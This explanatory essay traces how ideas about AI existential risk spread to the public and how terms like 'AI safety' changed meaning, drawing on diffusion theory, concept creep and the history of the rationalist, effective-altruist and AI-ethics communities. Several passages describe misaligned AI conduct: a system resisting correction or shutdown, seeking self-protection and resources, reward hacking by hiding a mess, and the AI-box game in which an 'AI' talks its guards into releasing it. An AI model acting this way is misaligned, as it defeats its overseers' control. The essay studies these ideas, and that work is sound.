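# How ideas about AI risk spread to the public, and how their meaning changed on the way

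## How ideas spread and how their meaning changes

The idea that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe began in small online and academic communities, but voters, legislators and heads of government now discuss it. As it spread, people who took up central terms such as "alignment", "AI safety" and "superintelligence" often used them to mean something other than what their first users meant. Both processes also occur with ideas outside AI. Since the 1940s, social scientists have studied how new ideas spread, and psychologists and philosophers have more recently studied how words for harms and dangers broaden in meaning as more people use them.

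In outline, the argument is that companies or governments may build AI systems more capable than people at planning, research, persuasion and most other work. Developers train these systems rather than writing out their goals line by line, so a system may end up with goals its developers did not intend. Such a system would have reason to avoid correction or shutdown, since either would keep it from reaching its goals, and people might fail to stop it if it were more capable than they are. The worst outcome would be human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Philosophers call the danger of such an outcome an existential risk.

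### Rogers's theory of diffusion

The American sociologist Everett Rogers set out the standard theory of how new things spread in *Diffusion of Innovations* (2003; first published in 1962). He defined diffusion as the process by which an innovation passes through certain channels, over time, among the members of a social system. An innovation is any idea, practice or object that people perceive as new, and his examples include Marxism, Christianity and a town's no-smoking ordinance. He expected such "idea-only" innovations to spread more slowly than tools, because other people cannot easily see who has adopted them.

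The total number of people who have adopted a new idea, plotted over time, usually forms an S-shaped curve. Few people adopt at first, then many do, and then the curve flattens because few are left. In the third edition of *Diffusion of Innovations*, Rogers (1983) compared the process to learning and to an epidemic. People adopt largely because they hear from others who already have, so the pace depends on the number of adopters multiplied by the number of people still to adopt. In a village of 100 people, that product is 475 with 5 adopters, 2,500 with 50, and 475 again with 95. The marketing scholar Frank Bass put a similar process into an equation that researchers can fit to data. Rogers placed the "take-off" between about 10 and 25 percent adoption, and thought that beyond this point probably nobody could stop a new idea from spreading further.

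If adoption dates follow a bell curve, a researcher can divide adopters into groups at fixed distances from the average date. Rogers set those distances using the standard deviation, the usual statistical measure of variation, and got five categories.

| Category | Share of adopters | Time of adoption | Rogers's sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovators | 2.5% | More than two standard deviations before the average | Venturesome; bring the idea in from outside |
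| Early adopters | 13.5% | Between two and one before | Respected; others ask their advice |
| Early majority | 34% | Between one before and the average | Deliberate; seldom lead |
| Late majority | 34% | Between the average and one after | Sceptical; adopt under pressure from peers |
| Laggards | 16% | More than one after | Traditional; look to the past |

Rogers took the percentages from the shape of a bell curve, not from a count of people. He called the categories "ideal types" and found no sharp breaks between them.

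Innovators rarely persuade everyone else, because their neighbours often regard them as deviants and put little trust in what they say. Persuasion depends more on opinion leaders, the people whom others ask for advice. They keep that position by being technically competent, accessible and respectful of the group's norms. Early adopters include more opinion leaders than any other category of adopter. Opinion leaders can also lead the opposition to an idea, and they lose their following if they begin to look like professional promoters. A few unusual people on a mailing list could work out the argument for AI risk in detail and still have little power to persuade a parliament, so the idea's spread depended heavily on who took it up after them.

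People can also hear of an idea without acting on it. Rogers divided an individual's decision to adopt an innovation into knowledge, persuasion, decision, implementation (putting it to use) and confirmation, when the adopter looks for reassurance and may give it up. Mass media spread knowledge quickly, but at the persuasion stage people want to know what an innovation would mean for them, and they ask others like themselves. Rogers found that very few people adopt an innovation until 20 or 30 percent of their group know of it. After that, each additional percentage point of awareness tends to bring several percentage points of adoption. A person can therefore know from a headline that some scientists fear extinction from AI and not believe them, or believe them and never vote, give money or change jobs because of it.

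The order of the stages can vary. After an official's lecture in a Korean village that Rogers studied, eighteen married women volunteered by a show of hands to have contraceptive devices fitted. Rogers attributed this to group pressure and thought that in such cases people may decide before they are persuaded. Threshold models, in which each person acts once enough others have, describe such pressure more formally. They also cover the preference cascade, a rapid change in which people voice views they had kept private.

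### The AI-risk idea on Rogers's five attributes

Some innovations spread within a few years and others take decades. Rogers explained much of the difference by five attributes of an innovation, as perceived by potential adopters rather than experts: relative advantage, compatibility, complexity, trialability and observability. *Diffusion of Innovations and HIV/AIDS* (Bertrand, 2004) is a precedent for applying them to a danger, since it used them to analyse the measures that prevent HIV transmission. The AI-risk idea, in the form most people would have met before capable chatbots existed, scores badly on these attributes, though the scoring is a matter of judgement.

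Relative advantage is the degree to which people see an innovation as better than what it replaces. The idea of AI risk replaces the comfortable assumption that people will stay in control of their machines. Anyone who gives up that assumption gains a worry but no protection, since one person's belief does not change what a laboratory builds. The relative advantage is therefore low for most people, though higher for a researcher or politician who can gain prestige by taking up the subject, because Rogers counted prestige as an advantage too. *Diffusion of preventive innovations* (Rogers, 2002) deals with innovations that require action now to avoid an unwanted condition later. They spread rather slowly, partly because the reward is delayed. If a precaution against AI succeeded, there would also be no disaster to point to, so nobody could easily show that the precaution had been necessary.

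Compatibility is how well an idea fits what people already value, believe and have experienced. The idea of AI risk is partly compatible. Films about machines that turn on their makers made it more familiar, but they also misled people by showing a machine that becomes conscious and hates humans, when the argument doesn't depend on hatred. Rogers opened his book with a case in which existing beliefs stood in the way of good advice. For two years a health worker named Nelida tried to persuade the housewives of Los Molinas, a Peruvian village of two hundred families, to boil their drinking water, but only eleven started doing so. Local custom held that boiled water was for the sick, so healthy villagers considered the advice improper for them.

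People adopt complex ideas more slowly, and the idea of AI risk is complex. It depends on several steps, each of which people dispute, and the danger comes from something nobody can touch. A housewife whom Rogers calls Mrs. C raised much the same objections to the idea of germs. She asked how microbes could survive in water that would drown a person, and how something too small to see or feel could hurt an adult. She also felt that poverty and hunger gave her enough to worry about. A sceptic about AI risk may likewise ask how software could hurt anyone, why its operators would not switch it off, and whether more urgent problems should come first.

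Trialability is the degree to which people can experiment with an innovation on a small scale. In a classic study of hybrid seed corn in Iowa, every farmer interviewed had tried the seed on part of the farm before planting all of it. People cannot try out a loss of control over AI on a small scale. Rogers counted learning from a peer's experience as a kind of vicarious trial, but no peer had experienced such a loss of control. Thought experiments and, later, laboratory tests on AI models were the nearest substitutes.

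Observability, the degree to which others can see an innovation's results, was low because the systems the argument concerned did not yet exist.

Scores like these suggest that the idea would spread slowly for a long time at first. Most people judge an innovation by what people like them say about it, and the early believers could offer only arguments. They also differed from most of their audience in education and vocabulary, a gap that Rogers called heterophily and blamed for much failed communication. A visible event can change this. When a chatbot that anyone can open writes a decent essay, people no longer need an argument to believe that AI is becoming powerful, and they have an example to discuss with friends. But they can see the capability without seeing an unintended goal or a catastrophe, so they may accept that AI is powerful without accepting the claims about its risks.

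Clear evidence doesn't guarantee that an idea will spread quickly, either. Rogers says that in 1601 the English captain James Lancaster gave lemon juice to the sailors on one of his four ships. They stayed healthy, while 110 of the 278 men on the other three ships had died of scurvy by the halfway point of the voyage. The British Navy did not adopt citrus until 1795. Competing remedies had their own supporters, and James Lind, the physician who confirmed the effect in 1747, was not prominent in naval medicine. There is also less evidence for the importance of observability than the theory's list of attributes suggests. Rogers noted a review of seventy-five studies in which Tornatzky and Klein found the strongest support for relative advantage, compatibility and complexity, and less for trialability and observability. So if the idea of AI risk spread slowly, its difficulty and its poor fit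 with ordinary beliefs are better-supported explanations than the lack of anything to see.

### Re-invention and three changes of meaning

People often change an innovation as they adopt and use it, which diffusion researchers call re-invention. Researchers began to study this in the 1970s, after about thirty-five years of treating an innovation as a fixed thing that people either took or refused. Rogers recalled interviewing an Iowa farmer in 1954 who described at length his own peculiar ways of using a weed spray, and Rogers recorded him on the questionnaire as an adopter. Rogers also reports a national survey of American schools in which 56 percent of adopters put only selected parts of an innovation into practice, and 20 percent of the adoptions involved large changes. Adopters do sometimes copy exactly, as when ten American states adopted California's Fair Trade Law of 1931 with its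 three serious typographical errors.

Rogers also listed the conditions that make re-invention likely, and the vocabulary of AI risk meets most of them. Re-invention is more common when an innovation is hard to understand, when adopters have little direct contact with its promoters or earlier users, and when it is a general concept with many applications. It is also more common when the innovation's parts are easy to separate and when people use it to solve many different problems. Local pride encourages it too, since adopters like to have their own version. In one case, two researchers spent a year following "differentiated staffing", an educational reform that was little more than a phrase, through four schools. They found that the phrase meant very different things to different staff members and nothing to some of them.

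Developers of an innovation often regard re-invention, in which adopters modify the innovation, as damage, but adopters generally like it. Rogers concluded that innovations people can re-invent spread faster and that adopters are more likely to keep them. An idea may therefore have to lose some of its original content to spread widely. Some effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good) later developed this worry into a "fidelity model" of outreach, where fidelity means how much of the original content survives transmission.

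Three kinds of change matter most when a term or research finding spreads. One is broadening, in which a term comes to cover more things than it did for its originators. The philosopher Kitsik (2025) discusses the example of "health" in *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention*. The word once meant the absence of disease or infirmity, but many people now take it to require complete well-being.

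Distortion occurs when people use a term or finding to make a claim that its originators did not make. In Los Molinas, the health service taught that boiling water killed germs. A woman whom Rogers calls Mrs. A boiled her water every morning, but she knew nothing of germ theory. She thought of herself as ill, and custom told the ill to avoid "cold" things, including raw water, which was considered very cold. Her reason for boiling water was a belief about hot and cold that the health service had never taught, and Rogers judged that she had adopted the innovation for the wrong reason.

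Repurposing happens when a group deliberately uses a term in a new sense for its own ends. From the 1980s, transnational feminist networks framed violence against women as a "human rights" issue. According to an account that Kitsik quotes, this increased mobilisation around the world. The networks could draw on commitments that governments and activists had already made in the name of human rights. Repurposing can also broaden a term, as it did here. Showing that a group repurposed a term requires evidence that it knew the older sense and had a use for a different one, whereas broadening can be unintentional.

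### Concept creep

The closest established theory of how meanings broaden is "concept creep", which the psychologist Nick Haslam (2016) set out in *Concept Creep*. He argued that psychology's concepts for the negative side of human life had steadily expanded, and he examined six of them: abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice. A concept expands horizontally when it takes in new kinds of harm and vertically when it takes in milder ones.

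The meaning of "bullying" expanded both horizontally and vertically. Haslam, Tse and De Deyne (2021) recount in *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* that researchers in the 1970s used the word for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and directed at someone weaker. It then spread horizontally to adults at work, shunning and online abuse, and vertically to acts that were unintentional, happened once, or targeted someone of equal or higher power.

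Haslam suggested that a growing cultural sensitivity to harm drives the process, and that a real decline in violence might also contribute, because the old words can then be applied to lesser threats. Some of the expansion may be deliberate. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications*, a 2024 paper on measuring changes of meaning, includes the work of "opprobrium entrepreneurs", Sunstein's term, among the proposed causes.

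The evidence that harm-related words have changed in meaning is decent for some words and patchy for others. Haslam and colleagues describe a study of about 800,000 psychology abstracts from 1970 to 2018, in which several harm terms became more frequent and some also broadened. For example, "addiction" shifted from substances towards behaviours such as gaming. In *The semantic inflation of "trauma" in psychology*, Baes, Vylomova and colleagues analysed a similar collection of 825,628 abstracts and found that researchers had come to use "trauma" in less severe contexts, possibly in connection with the word's rising frequency. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications*, however, describes the findings on vertical creep (the extension of a term to less severe cases) as mixed across anxiety, depression, grief, stress and trauma. Official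 psychiatric criteria did not loosen across the board between 1980 and 2013, although those for some disorders, including autism, did.

Haslam's own phrase spread beyond psychology. He told the journalist McBain (2022), in *How "trauma" became a front in the culture war*, that academic psychologists do not expect much impact outside their discipline, but his paper had drawn him into a public quarrel he had not foreseen.

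Concept creep applies most directly to words for harm. "Safety" names the absence of harm, but its meaning can widen in the same way. Kitsik observes that on some university campuses, safety has come to include feeling psychologically secure, which makes it easier to point to threats to safety. One would expect "AI safety" to widen similarly, to cover other kinds of harm and less severe ones. The theory is much less helpful for "superintelligence", which names a level of ability rather than a harm.

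Kitsik doubts the common objection that broadening a term muddles thought. Spanish speakers use one word, *dedos*, for fingers and toes without confusing them, and speakers who need a finer distinction can add a few words. She argues that broadening does change collective attention, which includes funding, time and space as well as thought. Strong words stir emotions and trigger commitments. A university that has publicly promised to act on harassment must deal with whatever people come to accept as harassment. Similarly, an institution with a budget for "AI safety" can spend it on whatever passes under that name, so the budget may grow while the people who first used the term lose their share of it.

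### Limits of the theory

Rogers himself described the most serious weakness of diffusion research, a "pro-innovation bias" that assumes everyone should adopt an innovation quickly and without altering it. The bias arose because the field grew up around hybrid corn, which was profitable for every farmer in the founding study, and because agencies that promote innovations paid for much of the later work. Successes are also easier for researchers to trace, since most failures leave no record. Any history of AI risk will similarly tend to pick out the terms that caught on. The field's vocabulary can also mislead. Rogers conceded that "laggard" is a bad name and that refusing an innovation may be rational. Someone who has heard the case for AI risk and finds it weak is not late in accepting it, and the shape of an adoption curve is not evidence that the idea is true.

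Diffusion can also stop before everyone adopts an innovation. Rogers's five categories cover only the people who eventually adopt it. In 1983 he gave the example of seat belts in the United States, whose use had levelled off at about 20 to 25 percent.

Believing a claim also differs from adopting a product. *Understanding Diffusion of Innovations*, a guide for practitioners, credits Rogers with finding that the five attributes account for 49 to 87 percent of the variation in the adoption of new products, but it would be rash to assume the same range applies to beliefs. A neighbour can see whether a farmer has planted a new seed, whereas belief is harder to observe and comes in degrees. A person may think extinction from AI is possible but very unlikely, or repeat the vocabulary without accepting the argument behind it. Even a sincere survey answer may not show the issue's salience, meaning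 how much it matters to that person compared with the cost of living or a sick parent.

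## The early communities and how they framed AI risk, 1990s to 2022

Scientists worried about losing control of machines long before anyone organised around the idea. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than people at designing machines could set off an "intelligence explosion". The first lasting community concerned with these risks formed on email lists in the 1990s.

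### Mailing lists, an institute and a website

The Extropians, a circle of technology enthusiasts around the philosopher Max More, ran an email list from 1991. They were transhumanists, meaning they wanted to use technology to overcome ageing, death and other human limits, and most of them looked forward to superhuman AI. Several people who posted on the list later shaped the argument about AI's dangers. They included Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a self-taught teenager, and Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher.

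In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He wanted to build superhuman AI quickly because he assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would also be good. Within a few years he gave up that assumption, and the institute turned to the problem of making such a machine "friendly".

Yudkowsky started another email list, SL4, in 2001. The name stood for "shock level 4", the top of a scale he had devised for how startling people find future technologies, and he meant the list for readers who no longer found anything on it startling. That kept beginners' objections out of the discussion, but it also gathered people very unlike the public they would later have to persuade.

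Some sceptics thought that people could keep a dangerous AI in a sealed computer by refusing to let it out. In 2002 Yudkowsky ran a rough test of this on SL4. He played the AI in typed conversations with sceptics who acted as guards, and two guards who had expected to refuse let him out. He did not publish the conversations, so readers had only the players' word for what happened, and the guards had little to lose because it was a game. But SL4 members could now discuss an event as well as an argument.

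From 2006 Yudkowsky wrote hundreds of blog posts about probability, bias and clear thinking, and in 2009 he moved them to a new website, LessWrong. He believed that people would dismiss the case for AI risk unless they first learned to reason better. He also wrote a very long Harry Potter fan fiction on the same themes. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many of today's most prominent safety researchers credit these writings with drawing them into the field. They usually spent months reading before they changed careers.

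The readers who stayed had much in common. Survey figures in *From Paperclips to Bombs* show that 56.5 percent of LessWrong members worked in computing, 67.1 percent were atheists, and 63.9 percent accepted consequentialist ethics, which judges acts by their results. Moderators read every newcomer's first contribution before it appears, and the votes of established users count for more. These rules keep out careless posts but also favour people who already write the way the community does.

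### Oxford and the donors

Bostrom brought the idea into universities. He defined existential risk in a 2002 paper, popularised the example of a paperclip-making AI in 2003, and founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The Oxford affiliation impressed philosophers more than it did computer scientists. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed the community as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion to what people feel towards a religious recruiter.

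Effective altruists were much easier to persuade. Their movement grew up in Oxford around 2010, and its main organisation shared offices with Bostrom's institute. At first they focused mostly on malaria nets and other cheap ways to save lives, but they compared causes by expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Bostrom published a calculation of this kind in 2013. If the future could hold 10¹⁶ human lives, and some action cuts the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, the expected gain is 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or 100 million lives.

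Anyone who accepts both numbers will find it hard to put malaria nets first. Critics doubt that anybody can estimate such tiny changes in probability, or deny that we owe people who may never exist as much as we owe people alive now. The Scottish philosopher William MacAskill named the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present choices "longtermism" in 2017, as the American political site Talking Points Memo recounts in *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* (2026).

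The movement's largest donors took longer to persuade. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, posted a long critique of Yudkowsky's institute on LessWrong and advised against giving it money. He thought developers might build AI as a tool that answers questions rather than an agent that acts in the world. Years of conversation with people in the community changed his mind. By 2016 he had made AI risk a priority at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that advises the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna on their giving. In 2017 the foundation granted 30 million dollars to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. It has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Transformer, which the foundation also funds, reports that the foundation has put more than 205 million dollars into work on transformative AI since January 2024.

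### The book, the conference and a research agenda

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), about minds far more intelligent than the best human ones, reached readers outside academic philosophy. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates also recommended it, and Sam Altman praised it on his blog some months before he and Musk helped found OpenAI. Stephen Hawking had published a warning about AI shortly before the book came out.

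A great many people learned of the idea through these endorsements. The endorsements did less to persuade machine-learning researchers, who did not look to Musk or Hawking for guidance on their field. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared worrying about AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

A conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 was better suited to AI researchers. The Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit led by the physicist Max Tegmark, invited them to meet people worried about catastrophe, and it kept journalists out. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, could speak to the researchers as a colleague. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, calls the meeting a landmark. More than 8,000 people signed the open letter that came out of it, and Musk gave $10 million for research grants.

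The letter asked for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and did not mention extinction. Signing it therefore showed agreement that AI systems should do what people want, which hardly any researcher would dispute, but not that the signer accepted Bostrom's argument. The organisers had represented that argument somewhat less faithfully in exchange for many more signatures, and they had made the subject respectable.

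In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues at Google, OpenAI and two universities went further in the same direction. They wrote that one need not invoke extreme scenarios to discuss accidents productively. Their main example was a cleaning robot. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, list the five problems that made up the agenda:

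- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter.
- **Reward hacking:** it earns its reward for seeing no mess by covering the mess up.
- **Scalable oversight:** its owner has no time to check every decision, so it must learn from occasional feedback.
- **Safe exploration:** it should try out new mopping methods, but not on an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

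Roytburg and Miller match several of these to older fears. Scalable oversight, for example, is a small version of the problem of supervising a superintelligence. Unlike the older problem, it could spread among engineers because they could run an experiment in an afternoon, see the result and publish it at an ordinary conference, which gave the idea the trialability and observability it had lacked. But an engineer could work on reward hacking for years without believing in a catastrophe.

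According to *Building the field of AI safety*, only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, compared with more than a thousand by 2025. AI safety still had no independent conference when *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* appeared in 2021, although workshops on the subject had become a regular part of the big machine-learning meetings.

### What the framing fixed and what it left out

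By 2014 the argument had taken a form that later arguments mostly kept. The danger came from an agent, a single system that chooses its actions to pursue a goal. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued that almost any goal would give such a system reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. Bostrom added that a machine could combine great intelligence with almost any goal, so nobody could assume that an intelligent machine would be kind. Extinction was the outcome to avoid, and people gave numerical estimates of its probability even when they had no past cases to base them on.

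Reasoning about agents in general let people work on AI risk decades early, because their arguments didn't depend on how engineers build a particular system. Using numbers let people who disagreed see how far apart they were. But the general arguments fitted some later systems poorly. A language model that has learned to continue text has no obvious single goal, and researchers still dispute how far the older reasoning applies to it.

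Members of the community also criticised this picture. Eric Drexler, who worked at Bostrom's institute, proposed in 2019 that advanced AI might consist of many limited services rather than one agent. That year Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described a gradual loss of control in which society comes to rely on measures that no longer track what people want. Neither account was as memorable as the image of a single rebellious machine.

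The standard argument also had little to do with who owns an AI system and whom it harms first. Wang observes that in existential safety the potential victim is always humanity as a whole, so the question "safety for whom?" hardly comes up. It comes up at once when a hiring program turns down women. Extinction would harm everyone, but companies and governments also make many decisions about AI that help some people and harm others.

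### The community's own theory of how ideas spread

By the mid-2010s, effective altruists had seen the meaning of one of their own ideas change as it reached the public. "Earning to give" means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. The full argument had many conditions, such as what someone else in the same job would do with the money. MacAskill and others gave the press a simpler version, and one headline told readers to join Wall Street and save the world. Some people concluded that effective altruism was mainly about making as much money as possible.

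In 2017, Kerry Vaughan, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, proposed the fidelity model. According to the model, how accurately an idea spreads depends on four features of the channel: how many ideas it can convey, how deeply it can treat them, whether the audience can respond, and whether people in that setting are open to changing their minds. A long private conversation does well on all four, while a political argument on Twitter fails on all of them.

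The fidelity model built on an older one by Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford mathematician, who distinguished awareness (how much people know of a set of ideas) from inclination (how favourably they feel towards it). Publicity that raises only awareness may win some supporters now and put off others who would have joined later. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* concluded that the Centre should move away from mass media and towards personal contact, local groups and detailed research. The Centre had also found inclination harder to change than awareness, so it concentrated on informing people who were already well disposed.

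*Memetic downside risks* (2020), by Convergence Analysis, a small research group that studied existential risk, describes unintended harm that arises because ideas evolve as people copy them, much as genes do. An idea may become simpler, more salient, more useful, or only seemingly more useful. For instance, the claim that a capable system's goals would lead it to resist correction could become the claim that robots will rebel, which is easier to remember and to mock. The paper recommends more caution about what to publish and more use of channels that convey ideas accurately. It is a conceptual paper that gives illustrations but does not measure how often ideas drift or in which direction.

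In practice these models favoured elites. Advocates talked to researchers, donors, officials and students at leading universities, and mostly didn't try to reach newspapers or voters. They had a good argument at the time that a handful of laboratories would make the important decisions, and that a dozen well-informed people inside them might matter more than a million worried people outside. Organisers also expected early recruits to shape the movement, so they cared a great deal about whom they attracted.

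However, people who understood the argument about AI risk did not always act as its proponents wanted. Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to work on AI safety, told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind find funding. Torres added that Altman credits Yudkowsky with interesting many people in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. DeepMind and OpenAI became two of the leading companies trying to build AGI. Their founders knew the full argument and decided that careful people like themselves should build the technology first. The fidelity model covers only whether people understand an idea correctly, so it does not help when they understand the idea and act against the advice.

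The published objection to the model came from a campaigner who had used social media for political causes for more than six years and had trained over 500 activists. In an unfinished draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, the campaigner accepted that social media is a low-fidelity channel but thought it a mistake to stay away. The campaigner argued that other people will describe a movement even if it stays silent, and newcomers will then meet a slightly wrong version of it, an "almost you". An official account, in the campaigner's view, can correct mistakes and send curious readers to something longer.

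This claim rests on experience rather than data, but Rogers's findings on mass media and re-invention support part of it. A community that insists on having its ideas repeated exactly will probably stay small. Many advocates later turned to the public, and Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* criticizes them for raising the alarm before building a broad coalition.

### An outside study of the field

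*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) is the best-known study of the community by outsiders. It treats AI safety as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, and examines how that community sustains itself through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and politics, told Hendrix that the research group began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to the field through his FTX Future Fund. She wanted to see how sudden wealth would affect a tight-knit community.

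Ahmed and colleagues open with an imagined student who worries about the ethics of computing. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the community's forums, takes a job building language models and in the evenings reads safety papers from the same forums. The student eventually notices that this community also shapes how companies, universities, journalists and policymakers think about AI. They say this is close to a real and common career. Each stage leads to the next, so a person can go from first curiosity to a paid job without leaving the network.

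Prizes had a similar effect. In September 2022 the Future Fund offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its own probability estimates about AI. Outsiders could enter and sceptics could in principle win, but entrants had to address the fund's questions in the fund's terms. This left little room for a historian or trade unionist who thought the probabilities were the wrong place to start. The prize lapsed two months later, when FTX went bankrupt.

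Funding also spread the ideas to people who had not sought them out. Ahmed told Hendrix about computer science professors who took Future Fund money to get out of teaching for a term and saw it as an ordinary grant. She had also seen people on the forums advise each other not to mention a project's ties to effective altruism. The complaint is serious because readers of research usually want to know who paid for it, but the interview does not show how common the practice was.

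Critics fear a monoculture, in which the same people fund, write and judge the research and so share the same blind spots. The publication Transformer describes donors, researchers and company staff in London and the San Francisco Bay Area who work, live and sometimes sleep together, and warns that they may mistake groupthink for truth. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim. One person coded the papers, and the sample is so small that the true share citing such a check could be as high as 28 percent.

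Other observers found more variety. The 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) disagreed more about what will go wrong, and what to do about it, than outsiders might expect. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, points to members in many countries and professions, including people who build AI for a living. His evidence is weaker than it looks, because his definition of the community includes almost anyone with doubts about AI, and any group that broad is bound to be diverse.

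It is also hard to tell whether the field is unusually closed. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, and economists and particle physicists also marry each other, cite each other and compete for the same grants. There is better evidence that the field depends on a few donors than that its members are unusually uniform in their opinions.

### The TESCREAL critique

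Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Torres went further and attacked the ideas themselves. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the publisher recalls that they coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was editing a series on modern eugenics. DAIR's *TESCREAL* page dates the term to 2023 and spells it out as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect a sudden leap to superhuman AI and want to steer it, and cosmists hope to spread transformed minds through space.

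In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres trace the wish to build AGI back to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, which sought to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. They argue that the movement's discriminatory attitudes survived along with its ambition. They also accuse the people building AGI of talking about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to escape responsibility for systems that harm marginalised groups. Torres told Hendrix that profit explains why large companies invested in AGI but not why anyone founded the laboratories, and that without the TESCREAL ideologies almost nobody would be discussing AGI today.

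Torres also objects to the term "existential risk". Most people who hear it think of everyone dying, not of lost potential, and many transhumanists take humanity's potential to include redesigning our species. Some writers also count our altered descendants as "humanity", so by their definition *Homo sapiens* could disappear without human extinction. A voter who supports "preventing existential risk" may therefore be endorsing only part of what the phrase was coined to cover. Torres calls this a trick, which implies an intention to mislead. But Bostrom and others published their definitions openly, so it is fairer to say that the public adopted the phrase without the definition.

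Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) collect the replies in *Views on AI aren't binary*. Researchers who work on catastrophic risk call the charge unfair, and some people outside their camp agree that the acronym groups distinct ideas together. Many effective altruists have no interest in leaving their bodies behind. Defenders add that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe. Talking Points Memo calls the popular versions of rationalism and longtermism absurd, but warns readers not to conclude that AI is fine.

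The history is broadly accurate. Bostrom and Yudkowsky came out of the transhumanist mailing lists, and Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a prominent eugenicist. This history is much weaker support for claims about the motives of people now working at AI companies, and Torres told Hendrix that many of them reject these visions or have never thought about them. An idea's origins can justify a closer look at it, but Wiener had reached a similar worry independently of the Extropians.

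### AI ethics and "stochastic parrots"

Gebru belonged to the AI ethics community, which had developed its own account of AI's dangers over the same years, drawing on work about discrimination, law and the sociology of technology. Its researchers founded groups such as Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (2014) and the Algorithmic Justice League (2016). Belfield lists both, alongside OpenAI, among the new organizations of the period. The harms these researchers studied were easier to observe than evidence for AI catastrophe. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Gebru, tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Their error rates were at most 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men and up to 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women.

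*Bridging the Gap* (2021) points out that the two communities disagreed about what counts as a good reason to worry. People in AI ethics wanted documented cases of harm, whereas those concerned with existential risk accepted arguments about systems that did not exist yet. Bristow and colleagues report that people in AI ethics objected that speculation about extinction took attention and money from people already being hurt, while their opponents compared working only on present harms to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*.

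Safety and ethics researchers also seldom worked together. Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations linked authors from the same field. But their method, which sorted papers by keyword, also suggests that many individuals worked in both fields, including 51 percent of the authors in their network.

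The best-known phrase from AI ethics comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which the linguist Emily Bender, Gebru and two colleagues published in March 2021. They asked whether language models had become too big. Training them used a lot of energy, and the people most exposed to climate change were unlikely to benefit from the models. Developers took more text from the internet than anyone could inspect, and that text over-represented young men in rich countries and contained a good deal of abuse. Bender and her colleagues wanted developers to choose and document their data carefully before building larger models.

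The parrot comparison came late in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", where it helped explain a further danger, that a language model's output could mislead readers. The paper described a language model as stitching together sequences of words according to how they combined in its training data, "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means governed by chance. Because the output is fluent, readers assume that somebody meant it, and they may then trust a false statement or take offence at an abusive one for which nobody is answerable.

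"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was famous before it was published. Google's managers had asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's ethical AI team, to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. She left in December 2020. She said Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned. Her co-author Margaret Mitchell lost her job at Google two months later and is listed on the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Thousands of people who would never have read a conference paper on training data heard about this one as a story about censorship and remembered its title.

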